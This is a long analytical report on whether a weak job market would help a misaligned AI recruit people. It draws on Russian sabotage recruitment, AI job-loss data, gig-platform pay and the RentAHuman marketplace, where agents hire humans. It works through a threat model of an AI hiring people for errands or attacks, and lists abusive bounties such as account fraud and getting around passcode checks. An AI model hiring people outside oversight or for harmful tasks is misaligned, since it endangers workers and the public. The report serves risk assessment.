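*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank, gives the fullest account of saboteurs' pay. It draws mainly on a November 2025 workshop in Warsaw with police, researchers and investigative journalists. Offers started at a few dollars for graffiti. Recruiters promised $400 for setting up a camera and up to $10,000 for the most serious crimes, such as murder. A Canadian teenager received about $600 for reconnaissance in Poland, and three saboteurs in another case received around $1,000 each.

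Nearly everyone would refuse these sums. Most people would not kill for $10,000 or any other amount, so the offers are little help in estimating the lowest payment a typical person would accept. When the offers work, it is because recruiters show them to enormous numbers of people. The outlet Vot Tak found more than 20 million advertisements with concealed offers of sabotage work in Telegram job chats between January and June 2026, according to The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries, offering $3,000 for arson attacks*. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security think tank, told OCCRP that such recruiting was "trash fishing", with very low success rates but minimal costs.

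The choice of job chats is evidence that recruiters expect people looking for work to be useful to them. More people would presumably read those chats in a slump. But the low cost of advertising also limits how much slack is worth. If N people see an offer b, and F(b) is the share willing to accept it, then

expected recruits = N × F(b)

A slump that made people 20% more likely to accept would bring in as many recruits as showing the offer to 20% more people. Reaching those extra people costs almost nothing for a recruiter who can post millions of advertisements. A slump would help the recruiter more once the advertisements had reached nearly everybody who might say yes, because posting them again would then add few recruits.

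Quoted prices also vary far more than a change in the job market could explain. In 2024 the recruiter who wrote to OCCRP's fictional Estonian offered $10,000 for burning a tank or an armored vehicle. In 2026 a recruiter offered Vot Tak's journalist $1,500 to burn a NATO military vehicle in Lithuania. The targets may have differed in value, and the recruiters may have been guessing. With prices varying this much, nobody could detect a 10 or 20% discount due to unemployment.

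Several participants in RUSI's workshop said that recruits often never receive the promised money. Dylan Earl's handlers reportedly cut his £9,000 fee because he had not waited for their final approval. An 18-year-old convicted of setting fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius got a used car instead of the €10,000 he expected.

If k is the chance of being paid, as the recruit sees it, the recruit accepts an offer b when k × b is at least as large as the reservation price p. The smallest promise that will work is therefore

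b = p ÷ k

Someone who would do a task for a guaranteed $1,000 needs a promise of $2,000 if he thinks he has only a 50% chance of being paid. A recruiter who doesn't intend to pay can promise $2,000 as cheaply as $1,000. Higher unemployment lowers the guaranteed payment people would accept, and so the promise they need, but this saves little money for a recruiter who often breaks promises. It helps the recruiter more when recruits doubt the largest offers or when keeping good people requires paying them reliably.

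### Why Ukrainians may be offered less

One workshop participant told RUSI that recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they pay people in Western Europe. This is the only direct claim about how pay differs between groups of recruits. At first sight, it suggests that hardship makes people much cheaper to hire.

Unemployment alone is unlikely to produce such a gap, because it can't cut a price by a larger percentage than it cuts w, the value of lawful work. For unemployment to cut the price by 90%, lawful work would have to be worth at most a tenth as much to Ukrainians as to Western Europeans. Even if half of Ukrainians had no job and no benefits, the average value of lawful work to them would fall by only half. A recruiter could also hire jobless people in Western Europe cheaply.

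Lower wages are a better explanation, at least for people still living in Ukraine, where average pay is a small fraction of pay in Germany or France. A wage gap that large could account for most of the difference on tasks that take time and seem harmless. It explains less about Ukrainians in Poland, who earn Polish wages, and the participant did not distinguish between the two groups. ICCT's data on travelers also suggest that wages matter more than unemployment. Many of the travelers came from Moldova, Serbia and Bulgaria and worked for a few hundred euros. In 2024 Bulgaria's unemployment rate was about 4%, below the EU average, but its labor costs were the lowest in the EU.

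Legal vulnerability could raise or lower the price of recruiting someone. A refugee convicted of sabotage may lose the right to stay, which makes being caught worse and should raise the pay they demand. But people who fear the authorities may be less likely to report a recruiter, and those who cannot work legally have a lower w. The lower w applies less to Ukrainians than to many other migrants, because the EU gave people fleeing the war the right to work. ICCT describes another vulnerability among refugees from areas under Russian occupation. The person who approached them was often someone they had known before the war, who had stayed behind and now worked for Russian military intelligence. An old acquaintance is easier to trust than a stranger, and some refugees might worry that refusing would put relatives at home at risk, though ICCT gives no evidence of such threats.

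The two groups may also be given different tasks. RUSI notes that some Ukrainians did not understand what they were really doing, and people in that position charge only for their time. If recruiters give Ukrainians more errands and Western Europeans more arson, average pay will differ even if both groups would ask the same for the same job.

The arsonist in the IKEA case was Ukrainian, and he expected €10,000, close to the £9,000 promised to Earl in London for a similar crime. These two cases show that the pay gap does not hold everywhere, though they can't disprove a claim about what often happens. On this evidence, low wages and different tasks probably explain more of the gap than unemployment does, but nobody has published the data on pay, work and legal status needed to settle this.

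### Where the attacks happen

Unemployment does not seem to determine where Russia can recruit, since the country with the most attacks has one of the lowest unemployment rates in the EU. Poland had 31 of the 151 incidents ICCT counted, and its unemployment rate was about 3% in 2024. France had 20 incidents, Germany and Lithuania 15 each, the United Kingdom 12 and Estonia 11. ICCT concludes that support for Ukraine influences the choice of targets most. Poland is also on the main supply route to Ukraine.

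Scandinavian countries strongly support Ukraine but had few incidents, which doesn't fit ICCT's explanation well. ICCT suggests that Russia may have left some operations there to Iran, which has links to a Swedish criminal network. Sweden's unemployment rate was above 8% in 2024, so explanations based on labour-market slack don't fit the region well either.

Adjusting for population changes the ranking. Estonia had about eight incidents per million people and Lithuania about five, compared with less than one in Poland. Unemployment in both Baltic states was above 7% in 2024, so these figures fit the unemployment explanation better than the raw counts do. But both countries also border Russia, firmly support Ukraine and have Russian-speaking minorities, and any of these could explain the attacks without unemployment.

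A more basic problem with comparing countries this way is that about half of the perpetrators did not live in the country they attacked. Two of the men who tried to burn military equipment in Lithuania in September 2024 had traveled from Spain, and the three who blew up a Polish railway line in November 2025 came in from Belarus and went straight back. Poland's low unemployment therefore doesn't rule out that weak job markets in the places recruits came from may have helped, but it does show that a tight local job market offers little protection when a recruiter can bring people in for a few hundred euros. It would also offer little protection against a misaligned AI that advertised in many countries, because the AI could always find somewhere that work was scarce or badly paid.

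### How often the plots fail

*Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) gives figures from the first ICCT and GLOBSEC report, which covered 110 incidents up to July 2025. The perpetrators carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21, a failure rate of 19%. The true rate must be higher, because intelligence services do not announce every plot they stop. According to The Moscow Times, the Financial Times reported that more plots had failed than succeeded. If that is right, and both sources count the same kinds of plot, the public data omit at least three quarters of the foiled ones.

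The newspaper blamed the recruits' lack of skill and poor secrecy. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in 2024 that criminals hired for cash were unreliable and unprofessional, and that the authorities could usually "roll them up pretty effectively". But German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and ICCT says they rarely identify the perpetrators. Some of those incidents may have had nothing to do with Russia.

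Calculating an arrest rate would require knowing how many people took part, including those who were never identified. ICCT's data covers only the 172 people who came to light. Ukraine's security service has documented more than 1,400 crimes commissioned by Russia since 2023, about 800 of them in 2025. Vot Tak found 47 Ukrainian verdicts for sabotage or terrorism from 2026, 33 of which mentioned recruitment through Telegram. Dividing verdicts by crimes would not give the chance of being caught, because trials take time and one verdict can cover several crimes. Arrests can also come late. Latvia detained three people in spring 2025 over a plot that had begun with an arson attack in autumn 2023.

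The lowest payment a recruit will accept depends on the risk they perceive, and many may expect to get away with the crime or receive a light sentence. RUSI says that courts often treat a recruit as an ordinary arsonist or vandal because prosecutors cannot prove a link to a larger campaign. The penalties then do little to deter others. If recruits see both the risk and the penalty as small, the lawful income they would give up accounts for more of the payment they require, so labor market slack has a larger effect on it.

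Russia has had a large supply of cheap recruits, but IISS found that sabotage had not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine, which was Russia's main aim. European defense spending also rose by about 12% in both 2024 and 2025. RUSI points out that failed attacks can still frighten the public and use up police time, so Russia can tolerate recruits who bungle the job. An AI that needed someone to disable one particular machine would need the attack to succeed, so it would gain less from a larger pool of untrained people.

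### Tracing payments and warning recruits

RUSI mainly proposes tracing the payments that saboteurs receive. In one case, analysts traced the payments to three saboteurs back to a single broker. If police noticed such a pattern early enough, they might identify other recruits as the broker paid them. But investigators usually learn which accounts to watch only after an arrest. Private tracing firms and police also hold different parts of the evidence, and payments cross borders faster than requests for legal help. RUSI wants governments to enforce identity checks at businesses that turn cryptocurrency into cash, which it considers the weakest point in the payment chain.

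RUSI gives no estimate of how many attacks tracing has prevented. Blocking a payment may have little immediate effect on a campaign that often fails to pay its recruits. The effect could grow over time, because recruiters who could not pay anybody would find it harder to keep reliable people or make their promises believable.

Removing the advertisements has not stopped them. In September 2024, Telegram restricted several channels in the EU after OCCRP's reporters asked about them, and its founder announced a wider crackdown. Vot Tak counted the 20 million advertisements less than two years later.

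Public warnings are meant to change what potential recruits believe. Germany launched a campaign called "Don't Become a Disposable Agent" in September 2025, according to Shields's *Russia's "Disposable" Agents*. In Ukraine, Frontliner's *Easy money from the enemy* tells readers that people who accept such jobs end up unpaid and facing years in prison. A person who believes this will expect a lower chance of being paid and a higher chance of being caught, so a recruiter has to promise more. Warnings also help people recognize that an odd errand may be sabotage. Those who do will want money to overcome their fear and reluctance, where otherwise they would want it only for their time. RUSI recommends aiming warnings at recent migrants, diaspora communities and teenagers.

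The effect of these campaigns is unknown. IISS's figures imply about 28 incidents in Germany from November 2024 to March 2025 (five to six a month) and about five in August and September 2026 (two to three a month). The German campaign began between those periods, but Russian activity also began shifting toward Poland, which had about 22 incidents in the last four months of 2025. Stronger European countermeasures probably contributed to an earlier fall in sabotage, in the first half of 2025, but it is also hard to prove what made Russia do less then (Small Wars Journal, 2025).

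RUSI also suggests rewarding people who report recruitment attempts. Anyone who receives one of these offers can send the police a copy, whereas paying for information in Iraq or Malaya meant finding someone who knew the insurgents. A slump would make both the job and the reward more tempting, but reporting an offer is much less risky than burning down a warehouse.

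## Online work platforms and the job market in 2026

Russia's recruiters posted their offers in job chats while unemployment in Europe was close to its lowest on record. The recruitment claim is about a much weaker job market, in which AI has taken over a large share of office work and left many people out of work. This had not happened in the United States or Europe by late 2026, though there are signs that young people are finding it harder to get the office jobs most exposed to AI.

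### Unemployment at the end of 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). About 6.9 million people were unemployed, compared with 7.8 million in November 2025. Another 4.5 million worked part time involuntarily, and 1.5 million were marginally attached to the labor force. Together these figures imply a U-6 rate of about 7.5%.

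The unemployment rate fell over the year because the labor force shrank by about a million, while the number of people in work fell by only about 120,000. The participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking, so the lower figure may miss some people who would still take a job. If participation had stayed at 62.5% and all the extra people in the labor force had been unemployed, the rate would have been about 5.1%.

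The hidden slack is probably smaller, because many of the people who left the labor force may have retired or gone back to school. The number of people outside the labor force who said they wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million, and participation has changed little since January. The country also needs fewer new jobs than it used to. Dean Baker, an economist quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), said that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising.

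Economists read the November figures differently. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who thought the economy was "at or very near full employment", and Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union, who saw a "low hire, low fire" market. Both could be right, since people with jobs are mostly keeping them, while anyone who needs a new one faces a slow search. Hourly wages rose 3.0% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour of lawful work bought slightly less than a year earlier, even though unemployment had fallen.

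Unemployment rose in much of Europe, but not by much. The rates below come from Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026).

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Germany | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| European Union | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Italy | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| Estonia | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| France | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| Spain | 10.2% | 10.3% |

The unemployment rate among people under 25 in the EU was 15.9%. The gap in unemployment between Czechia and Spain is far larger than any of these changes over the year, which matters if a principal can hire across borders.

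### Has AI reduced the number of jobs?

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for many American firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations. It grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers in exposed jobs are therefore about 19% below where they would be if their numbers had kept pace:

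1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The change affected the number of jobs more than base pay.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe the gap without claiming that AI caused all of it. The gap shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it is hard to explain the gap by interest rates alone, because it grew from 15% to 19% in about a year, long after rates had peaked, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

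Two studies based on the official household survey are less alarming. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed people from month to month and found that young people without jobs entered the most exposed occupations at about the same rate as before, relative to people aged 30 to 49. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of a quarter. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure did not rise significantly either.

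These results do not necessarily contradict the payroll data. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop is missing from payrolls in the exposed occupations, but she is not unemployed. Her outside option is worse than it would have been, but she still has a wage to lose.

The Federal Reserve's regional banks disagree about who is struggling to find work. In January 2026 the Dallas Fed attributed the fall in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labor force, and thought the effect on total unemployment was slight. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Cleveland Fed paper, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find new jobs. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent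 Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), a Richmond Fed paper, also found that unemployed people were taking longer to find work, particularly in exposed occupations.

Long job searches after a layoff matter more for recruitment than delays in finding a first job, because laid-off workers may run out of savings, while many new graduates can live with their parents. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs analysts found displaced workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest and that finding a job was taking about five weeks longer. In November, 1.9 million Americans had been unemployed for at least 27 weeks, which is longer than regular unemployment benefits last in most states. In Brazil, crime among laid-off workers rose when their benefits ended. The long-term unemployed, who make up 28% of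 the unemployed, are therefore the most important group to monitor.

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

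Payroll studies are a poor guide to what has happened to freelancers, because ADP's sample contains only full-time employees. Many freelancers sell writing, translation or code, which AI can now produce, and clients can stop buying from them without laying anyone off. Official measures of slack also capture freelancers poorly, so they could have lost a substantial amount of work without it appearing in most of the figures above.

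### Forecasts of mass job loss

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (cited in an earlier version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025). Fairlie and Wu collect several later views. In 2026 Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that new graduates might face their highest unemployment rate in years even without a recession, and Bill Gates was "especially worried about young people". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had expected more displacement by now.

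Fairlie and Wu's data from the summer do not support Fink's worry. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030. The number of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen by about 11% in three and a half years, so losses would have to speed up a great deal for him to be right, which they might. The investor Marc Andreessen argues that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting, and that firms used it as an excuse for the cuts. If he is right about the date, data ending in mid-2026 would cover only the first few months of any real effect.

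Even if Amodei is right, losing half of entry-level office jobs would not by itself mean mass unemployment, because many of those affected would find other work. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to respond by creating jobs in areas such as care and education rather than relying on cash payments. He argues that "tighter job markets give workers options", which in this report's terms means a higher w. Cash would also help if people accept illegal work mainly because they have run out of money.

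### Do people who lose their jobs turn to online platforms?

Huang, Burtch and colleagues (2020), in *Unemployment and Worker Participation in the Gig Economy*, compared unemployment in US counties with the number of residents working through a large online labor market. A 1% increase in county unemployment was associated with a 21.8% increase in the number of residents active on the platform, who also bid for many more projects. The 1% almost certainly means one percentage point, because a rise from 5% to 5.05% could hardly have such a large effect.

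The percentage is large partly because few people use these platforms to begin with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a county has 50,000 workers and 50 of them are active on the platform. If unemployment rises by one percentage point, 500 more people are out of work but only about 11 more are active on the platform, so most people who lose a job don't turn to it.

The response was stronger in counties with better internet access, younger and more educated residents, and social ties spread over a wider area. Young, educated people also seem to have the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI, so AI job losses might push more people onto platforms than an ordinary slump in construction or manufacturing would. The study shows an association across counties, and a local shock could affect both unemployment and online work. But the platform's clients can be anywhere, so a weak local economy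 should have little effect on the number of jobs on offer.

*The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of online gig workers in 2020, found a similar but temporary response. Workers on one platform supplied 23% more labor between the declaration of a national emergency in March and the end of April. The increase shrank in May and June and had disappeared by July and August, although US unemployment was still above 8%. People already on the platform must have been working more, because there was no rush of new workers. Unemployment and public health restrictions explained the increase better than fear of infection did. A principal recruiting during a slump might have access to the extra labor for only a few months.

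### Low pay on Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where clients post small tasks, such as labeling a picture, and set the pay. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the labor supply elasticity there is about 0.1, which means a client who cuts pay by 10% loses only about 1% of willing workers.

The working paper, by Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), explains the two methods they used. One relied on about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. If pay matters a lot to workers, better-paid tasks should fill much faster. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

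ln(time to fill) = −η × ln(pay) + effect of other features + error

where η is the elasticity. The other features are a problem, since a task may pay more because it is tedious. The researchers therefore used machine learning to predict both the pay and the time to fill from the task's description, length and other details, and then compared only the parts that the predictions missed. This gave an elasticity of about 0.08. Doubling the pay would shorten the wait by only 5 or 6%.

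The other method used data from five earlier experiments that set pay at random. In three, different workers saw different offers for the same task, and the elasticities were between 0.05 and 0.11. In the other two, researchers offered people who had already accepted a task more work for a random bonus, and the elasticities were between 0.1 and 0.5. Randomly chosen pay cannot reflect how tedious a task is, so the close agreement between the two methods makes the low figure more believable.

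A low elasticity gives requesters a lot of power over pay, which economists call monopsony power. If each worker produces something worth v to the requester and the number of workers rises with pay b in proportion to b^η, the requester's profit is proportional to (v − b) × b^η. This is largest when

b = v × η ÷ (1 + η)

With η = 0.1, the most profitable payment is about 9% of the work's value. VoxEU's *Monopsony in online labour markets*, a summary by the same researchers, puts pay at less than 20% of the work's value if requesters fully use their power. Requesters may have this power because workers prefer some tasks to others, or find it too much trouble to compare what hundreds of tasks pay. A shortage of requesters does not seem to be the reason.

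Requesters could pay very little even before the slump, and a slack job market would add little to this power. With an elasticity of 0.1, a 20% cut in reservation prices would lead only about 2% more of the workers already on the site to accept a given task. This applies only to tasks people regard as harmless. The elasticity for dangerous work could be much higher, and the former fighters' answers in Liberia implied a figure of about 1.5.

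### Many profiles, few regular workers

Far more people sign up for online work than do it. *How many online workers are there in the world?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) estimated that freelancing platforms had 163 million registered profiles worldwide. About 14 million of these, or 9%, had ever obtained work, and 3.3 million, or 2%, had completed at least ten projects or earned at least $1,000. The Oxford Internet Institute's *How big is the online labour workforce?* reports that the number of accounts had grown much more since 2015 than the amount of work completed.

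Fewer people are waiting for a job than the other 149 million profiles suggest, because some people have profiles on several sites and many probably signed up, looked around and never came back. The same caution applies to the number of profiles on RentAHuman, the marketplace where AI agents hire people. But even a small fraction of 149 million would be a very large pool of people who wanted online work and did not get it, and that pool existed before AI had much effect on employment.

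Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, counted active job seekers on a large freelancing platform from January 2008 to June 2010. In an average month, about 16,600 people applied for 5,600 hourly jobs, and buyers hired only 1,100 of the applicants, or one in 15. With this much competition, one might expect pay to fall until it barely covered what workers gave up to do the job.

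Competition among applicants did not push pay down to workers' costs. Stanton and Thomas estimate that hired workers charged about 28% more than their costs, including the value of their time, and kept 46% of the total gain from each hire. One reason is that buyers looked at only about 18 applicants on average, usually the earliest, so most applicants were never considered. Another is that buyers cared a great deal about whom they hired. A one-standard-deviation difference in workers' characteristics affected demand as much as a 38% change in pay. The same worker bid only about 3.6% less as the sixtieth applicant than as one of the first ten.

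The platform data are old, but the 113 workers Stanton and Thomas surveyed in 2023 reported similar margins, of 23 to 38%. Workers also do better on this platform than on Mechanical Turk because they set their own prices. On Mechanical Turk, the requester sets one price and loses very few workers by setting it low.

### Lower pay or more applicants?

On a platform where workers bid, slack could lower pay by squeezing their margins or by lowering their costs. Competition can squeeze only so far. If a worker charges 28% more than his costs and competition wipes out the whole margin, his pay falls by

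1 − (1 ÷ 1.28) ≈ 22%

and the small discount offered by late applicants suggests that the actual fall would be much smaller. A fall in costs has no such limit. A worker whose other offers have dried up can afford to bid less, and Stanton and Thomas found that freelancers adjusted their bids when exchange rates changed how online pay compared with local work. If margins stayed at 28%, a 10% fall in the value of a worker's time would lower his bid by about 10%.

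However, a slump in one country would affect only some of the bidders. Suppose US unemployment rose from 4% to 7%. If Huang and colleagues' estimate held for a change this large, about 65% more Americans would be active on the platform. If Americans had made up a fifth of all applicants (an invented figure), the total would rise by 13%, from 16,600 to about 18,800 a month. With hiring unchanged, one applicant in 17 would get a job instead of one in 15. Buyers would still look at about 18 people, many of them in countries the slump hadn't affected.

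A weaker job market would therefore mainly add applicants to platforms that already have too many, and would lower pay only modestly. A principal with a simple errand would gain little from the extra applicants but might gain more from better ones. If AI puts educated workers out of work, some will take jobs they would once have ignored, and a principal could hire a former analyst for what it used to pay someone less able. Buyers treat a typical difference between workers as equivalent to a 38% change in pay, so better applicants could be worth more than any likely fall in wages.

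All of these platforms offer work that people can do from anywhere, but an AI agent often needs someone in a particular place. An oversupply of freelancers on another continent would not help it get a parcel collected. In a small town, only a few people may be willing to run errands for a stranger, so a handful of layoffs there could noticeably increase the number available.

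## RentAHuman: a marketplace where AI agents hire people

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can find people near a given place and pay them for errands, such as collecting a package or photographing a shop. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani opened it on February 1, 2026. The site shows that many people are willing to sign up to work for AI systems. It provides much weaker evidence on whether unemployment makes people more willing, because there are no published data on how many of those who signed up have jobs.

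### How an agent hires someone

*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how an AI agent hires someone through the site. A developer first connects the agent through either an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The agent can then search for people by location, skill and hourly rate. It can message one of them directly, or post a bounty (a task with a stated payment and number of openings) and choose among the applicants.

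The site holds the agent's payment in escrow while the worker does the job. The worker sends proof, usually a photo marked with the time or place, and once the agent approves it, the site releases the money. Listing a profile is free, a verified account costs $9.99 a month, and the site keeps a share of each payment.

A human may be involved at several points. According to the setup instructions for RentAHuman's agent software, an agent can register itself or link its account to a human operator. Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, notes that the site's documentation also allows for a person to approve payments. People can also post bounties through the ordinary website without using an AI.

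Escrow would help a misaligned agent acting alone, because the worker would need to trust only the site. The agent would still need money, and the site would have a record of what the agent asked people to do.

### Many profiles, few jobs

In December 2026, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries but didn't give the number of tasks posted or paid for. In March, Tani told Becher that people had completed at least 5,500 jobs. The site had about 590,000 registered workers at the time, so if the total was close to 5,500, fewer than 1% of them had done a job.

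Becher also reports 11,300 active bounties, but this figure probably counts places for workers rather than separate bounties. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public bounty on February 20 and found 303, while the homepage showed 12,049. Those 303 bounties had exactly 12,049 places in total, so a single request for 500 people to follow a social media account would have added 500 to the homepage figure. The site had 539,000 registered workers at the time, or about 1,800 for every bounty.

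Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, earned nothing in two days of looking for work on RentAHuman, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*. No agents contacted him when he offered to work for $5 an hour. He then applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI startup, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

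Rogers's experience suggests that low demand was the main problem for workers. Cutting his price did not bring him offers, because few clients were hiring at any price. If unemployment rose, more people would compete for the same few jobs, as on the older freelancing platforms. But Adi's messages show that a client can have trouble getting a particular person to do a particular job, even with hundreds of thousands of profiles available.

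### What the bounties paid

Mehta and Deshkumar left out two joke bounties of about a million dollars each. The rest offered between $1 and $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25, and more than a third offered less than $10. These are advertised amounts, and many of the workers may never have received them.

The median bounty attracted 29 applications, and one attracted 7,815. The paper gives the total number of applications as 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in a table. The lower figure is probably right, because it matches the sum of the applications in each channel and the percentage of views that led to an application. The paper is also inconsistent about how many places had been filled. The text implies 295, or 2.4%, while the table gives 0.8%. Either way, nearly all the places were unfilled, although there were more than two applications for each.

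Requesters had marked 37 bounties as completed, but 35 of these had no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some requesters got the work for free by asking people to do it as part of their application. One of the researchers tested this by applying for a bounty to follow an Instagram page, following it and sending a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. The 35 cases are not necessarily all fraud, because some requesters might have changed their minds or found someone elsewhere. But, as with Russia's recruits, workers who expect not to be paid will want to be promised more money.

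### Was an AI really hiring?

The site gives each client an identifier based on how the client connects. Of the 303 bounties, 47 came through MCP, 52 through the API and 204 through the website. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore count 99 bounties, about a third, as posted through software channels. That share fell to about a quarter after the first few days.

A bounty posted through a software channel may not have come from an autonomous AI, because a person can write a task and send it through the API, or tell an agent exactly what to post. An agent can also post through a web browser, where its bounty would look like a human's, so Mehta and Deshkumar call one third a lower bound on automated posting. The share of bounties that an AI decided to post could be far smaller than one third.

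The researchers also found other signs of automation. One account posted 20 bounties, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names. Other accounts reused the same wording or told workers to send their results to an address that only a program on the client's computer could read. This is good evidence that software sent the posts, but a person with a list of tasks and a short script could produce the same pattern. To show that an AI was acting on its own, researchers would need to know who set its goal and whether anybody reviewed the task.

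Mehta and Deshkumar describe agents with misaligned goals as "partially observed" on the site. Their examples include an account called Cursor Agent, which posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a coding program, and an agent called Clawdia, which asked someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man in Barcelona at an exact time. Neither example shows an agent doing something its user would have objected to, so they are weak evidence of misalignment.

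Workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. In the site's data, 300 of the 303 bounties carried the label "human", including all 99 posted through software channels.

A later analysis found more listings labeled as coming from AI. In *Hire a human*, an El País article, Pérez Colomé (2026) reports that MIT researcher Iman YeckehZaare examined 779 listings. Of these, 676 (87%) were labeled "human", 72 had labels naming an agent or bot, and 31 were labeled "other". YeckehZaare warned that nobody can check these labels using public data. The human share may be too high if software channels still use the "human" label by default, or too low if some people pose as bots for publicity. Liteplo agreed that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings.

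Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist, arranged a job on the site himself, paying someone $70 to stand in central Budapest for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." Many of the other jobs publicized as work for an AI may also have been a human's idea.

People applied to the listings without being able to check whether the client was human, so a real AI could probably have hired them on the same terms. The listings can therefore help estimate how many people an AI could recruit, even if humans were behind some of them, but they are poor evidence of how often AI agents decide for themselves to hire someone.

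### Walking in circles in Porto

Pérez Colomé describes a listing that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto City Hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing included no reason for the task, and somebody completed it.

The worker could see that walking in a public square was harmless and may have felt no need to ask what the task was for. The pay works out at €54 an hour, not counting the time it took to get to the square. The client probably had to pay only for the worker's time, and did not need a cover story.

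The Porto listing shows that someone was willing to do an unexplained errand for a few euros when unemployment in the EU was about 6%. It is only one job, though, and it does not show that people would do any job without an explanation. A request to film the back door of a bank every night would make more people suspicious.

### Six kinds of abuse

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the bounties they considered abusive into six classes. The prices below are the medians they report for each.

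| Kind of task | Bounties | Median price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account for pay |
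| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

These classes add up to 35 bounties, or 12% of the sample. But when the researchers tested rules for detecting abuse, they counted 51 abusive bounties, or 17%, and they do not explain the difference in the paper.

The researchers' measure of how well they agreed is also doubtful. Two people classified every bounty separately and disagreed about 24 of them. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where

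κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

With 24 disagreements in 303 bounties, kappa can be at most about 0.84. If each rater considered 12 to 17% of the bounties abusive, kappa would be roughly 0.6 to 0.7, which is still reasonable agreement but leaves more doubt about borderline cases.

Some of the tasks Mehta and Deshkumar counted as abuse look innocent, such as the soft drink in Barcelona and the calls to a public library that made up seven of the 12 reconnaissance bounties. They included these because someone could use the same method to gather information for an attack. Other tasks were more worrying, such as a request to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them. Abuse is also common on sites designed for human clients. The paper cites earlier research that found it in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com.

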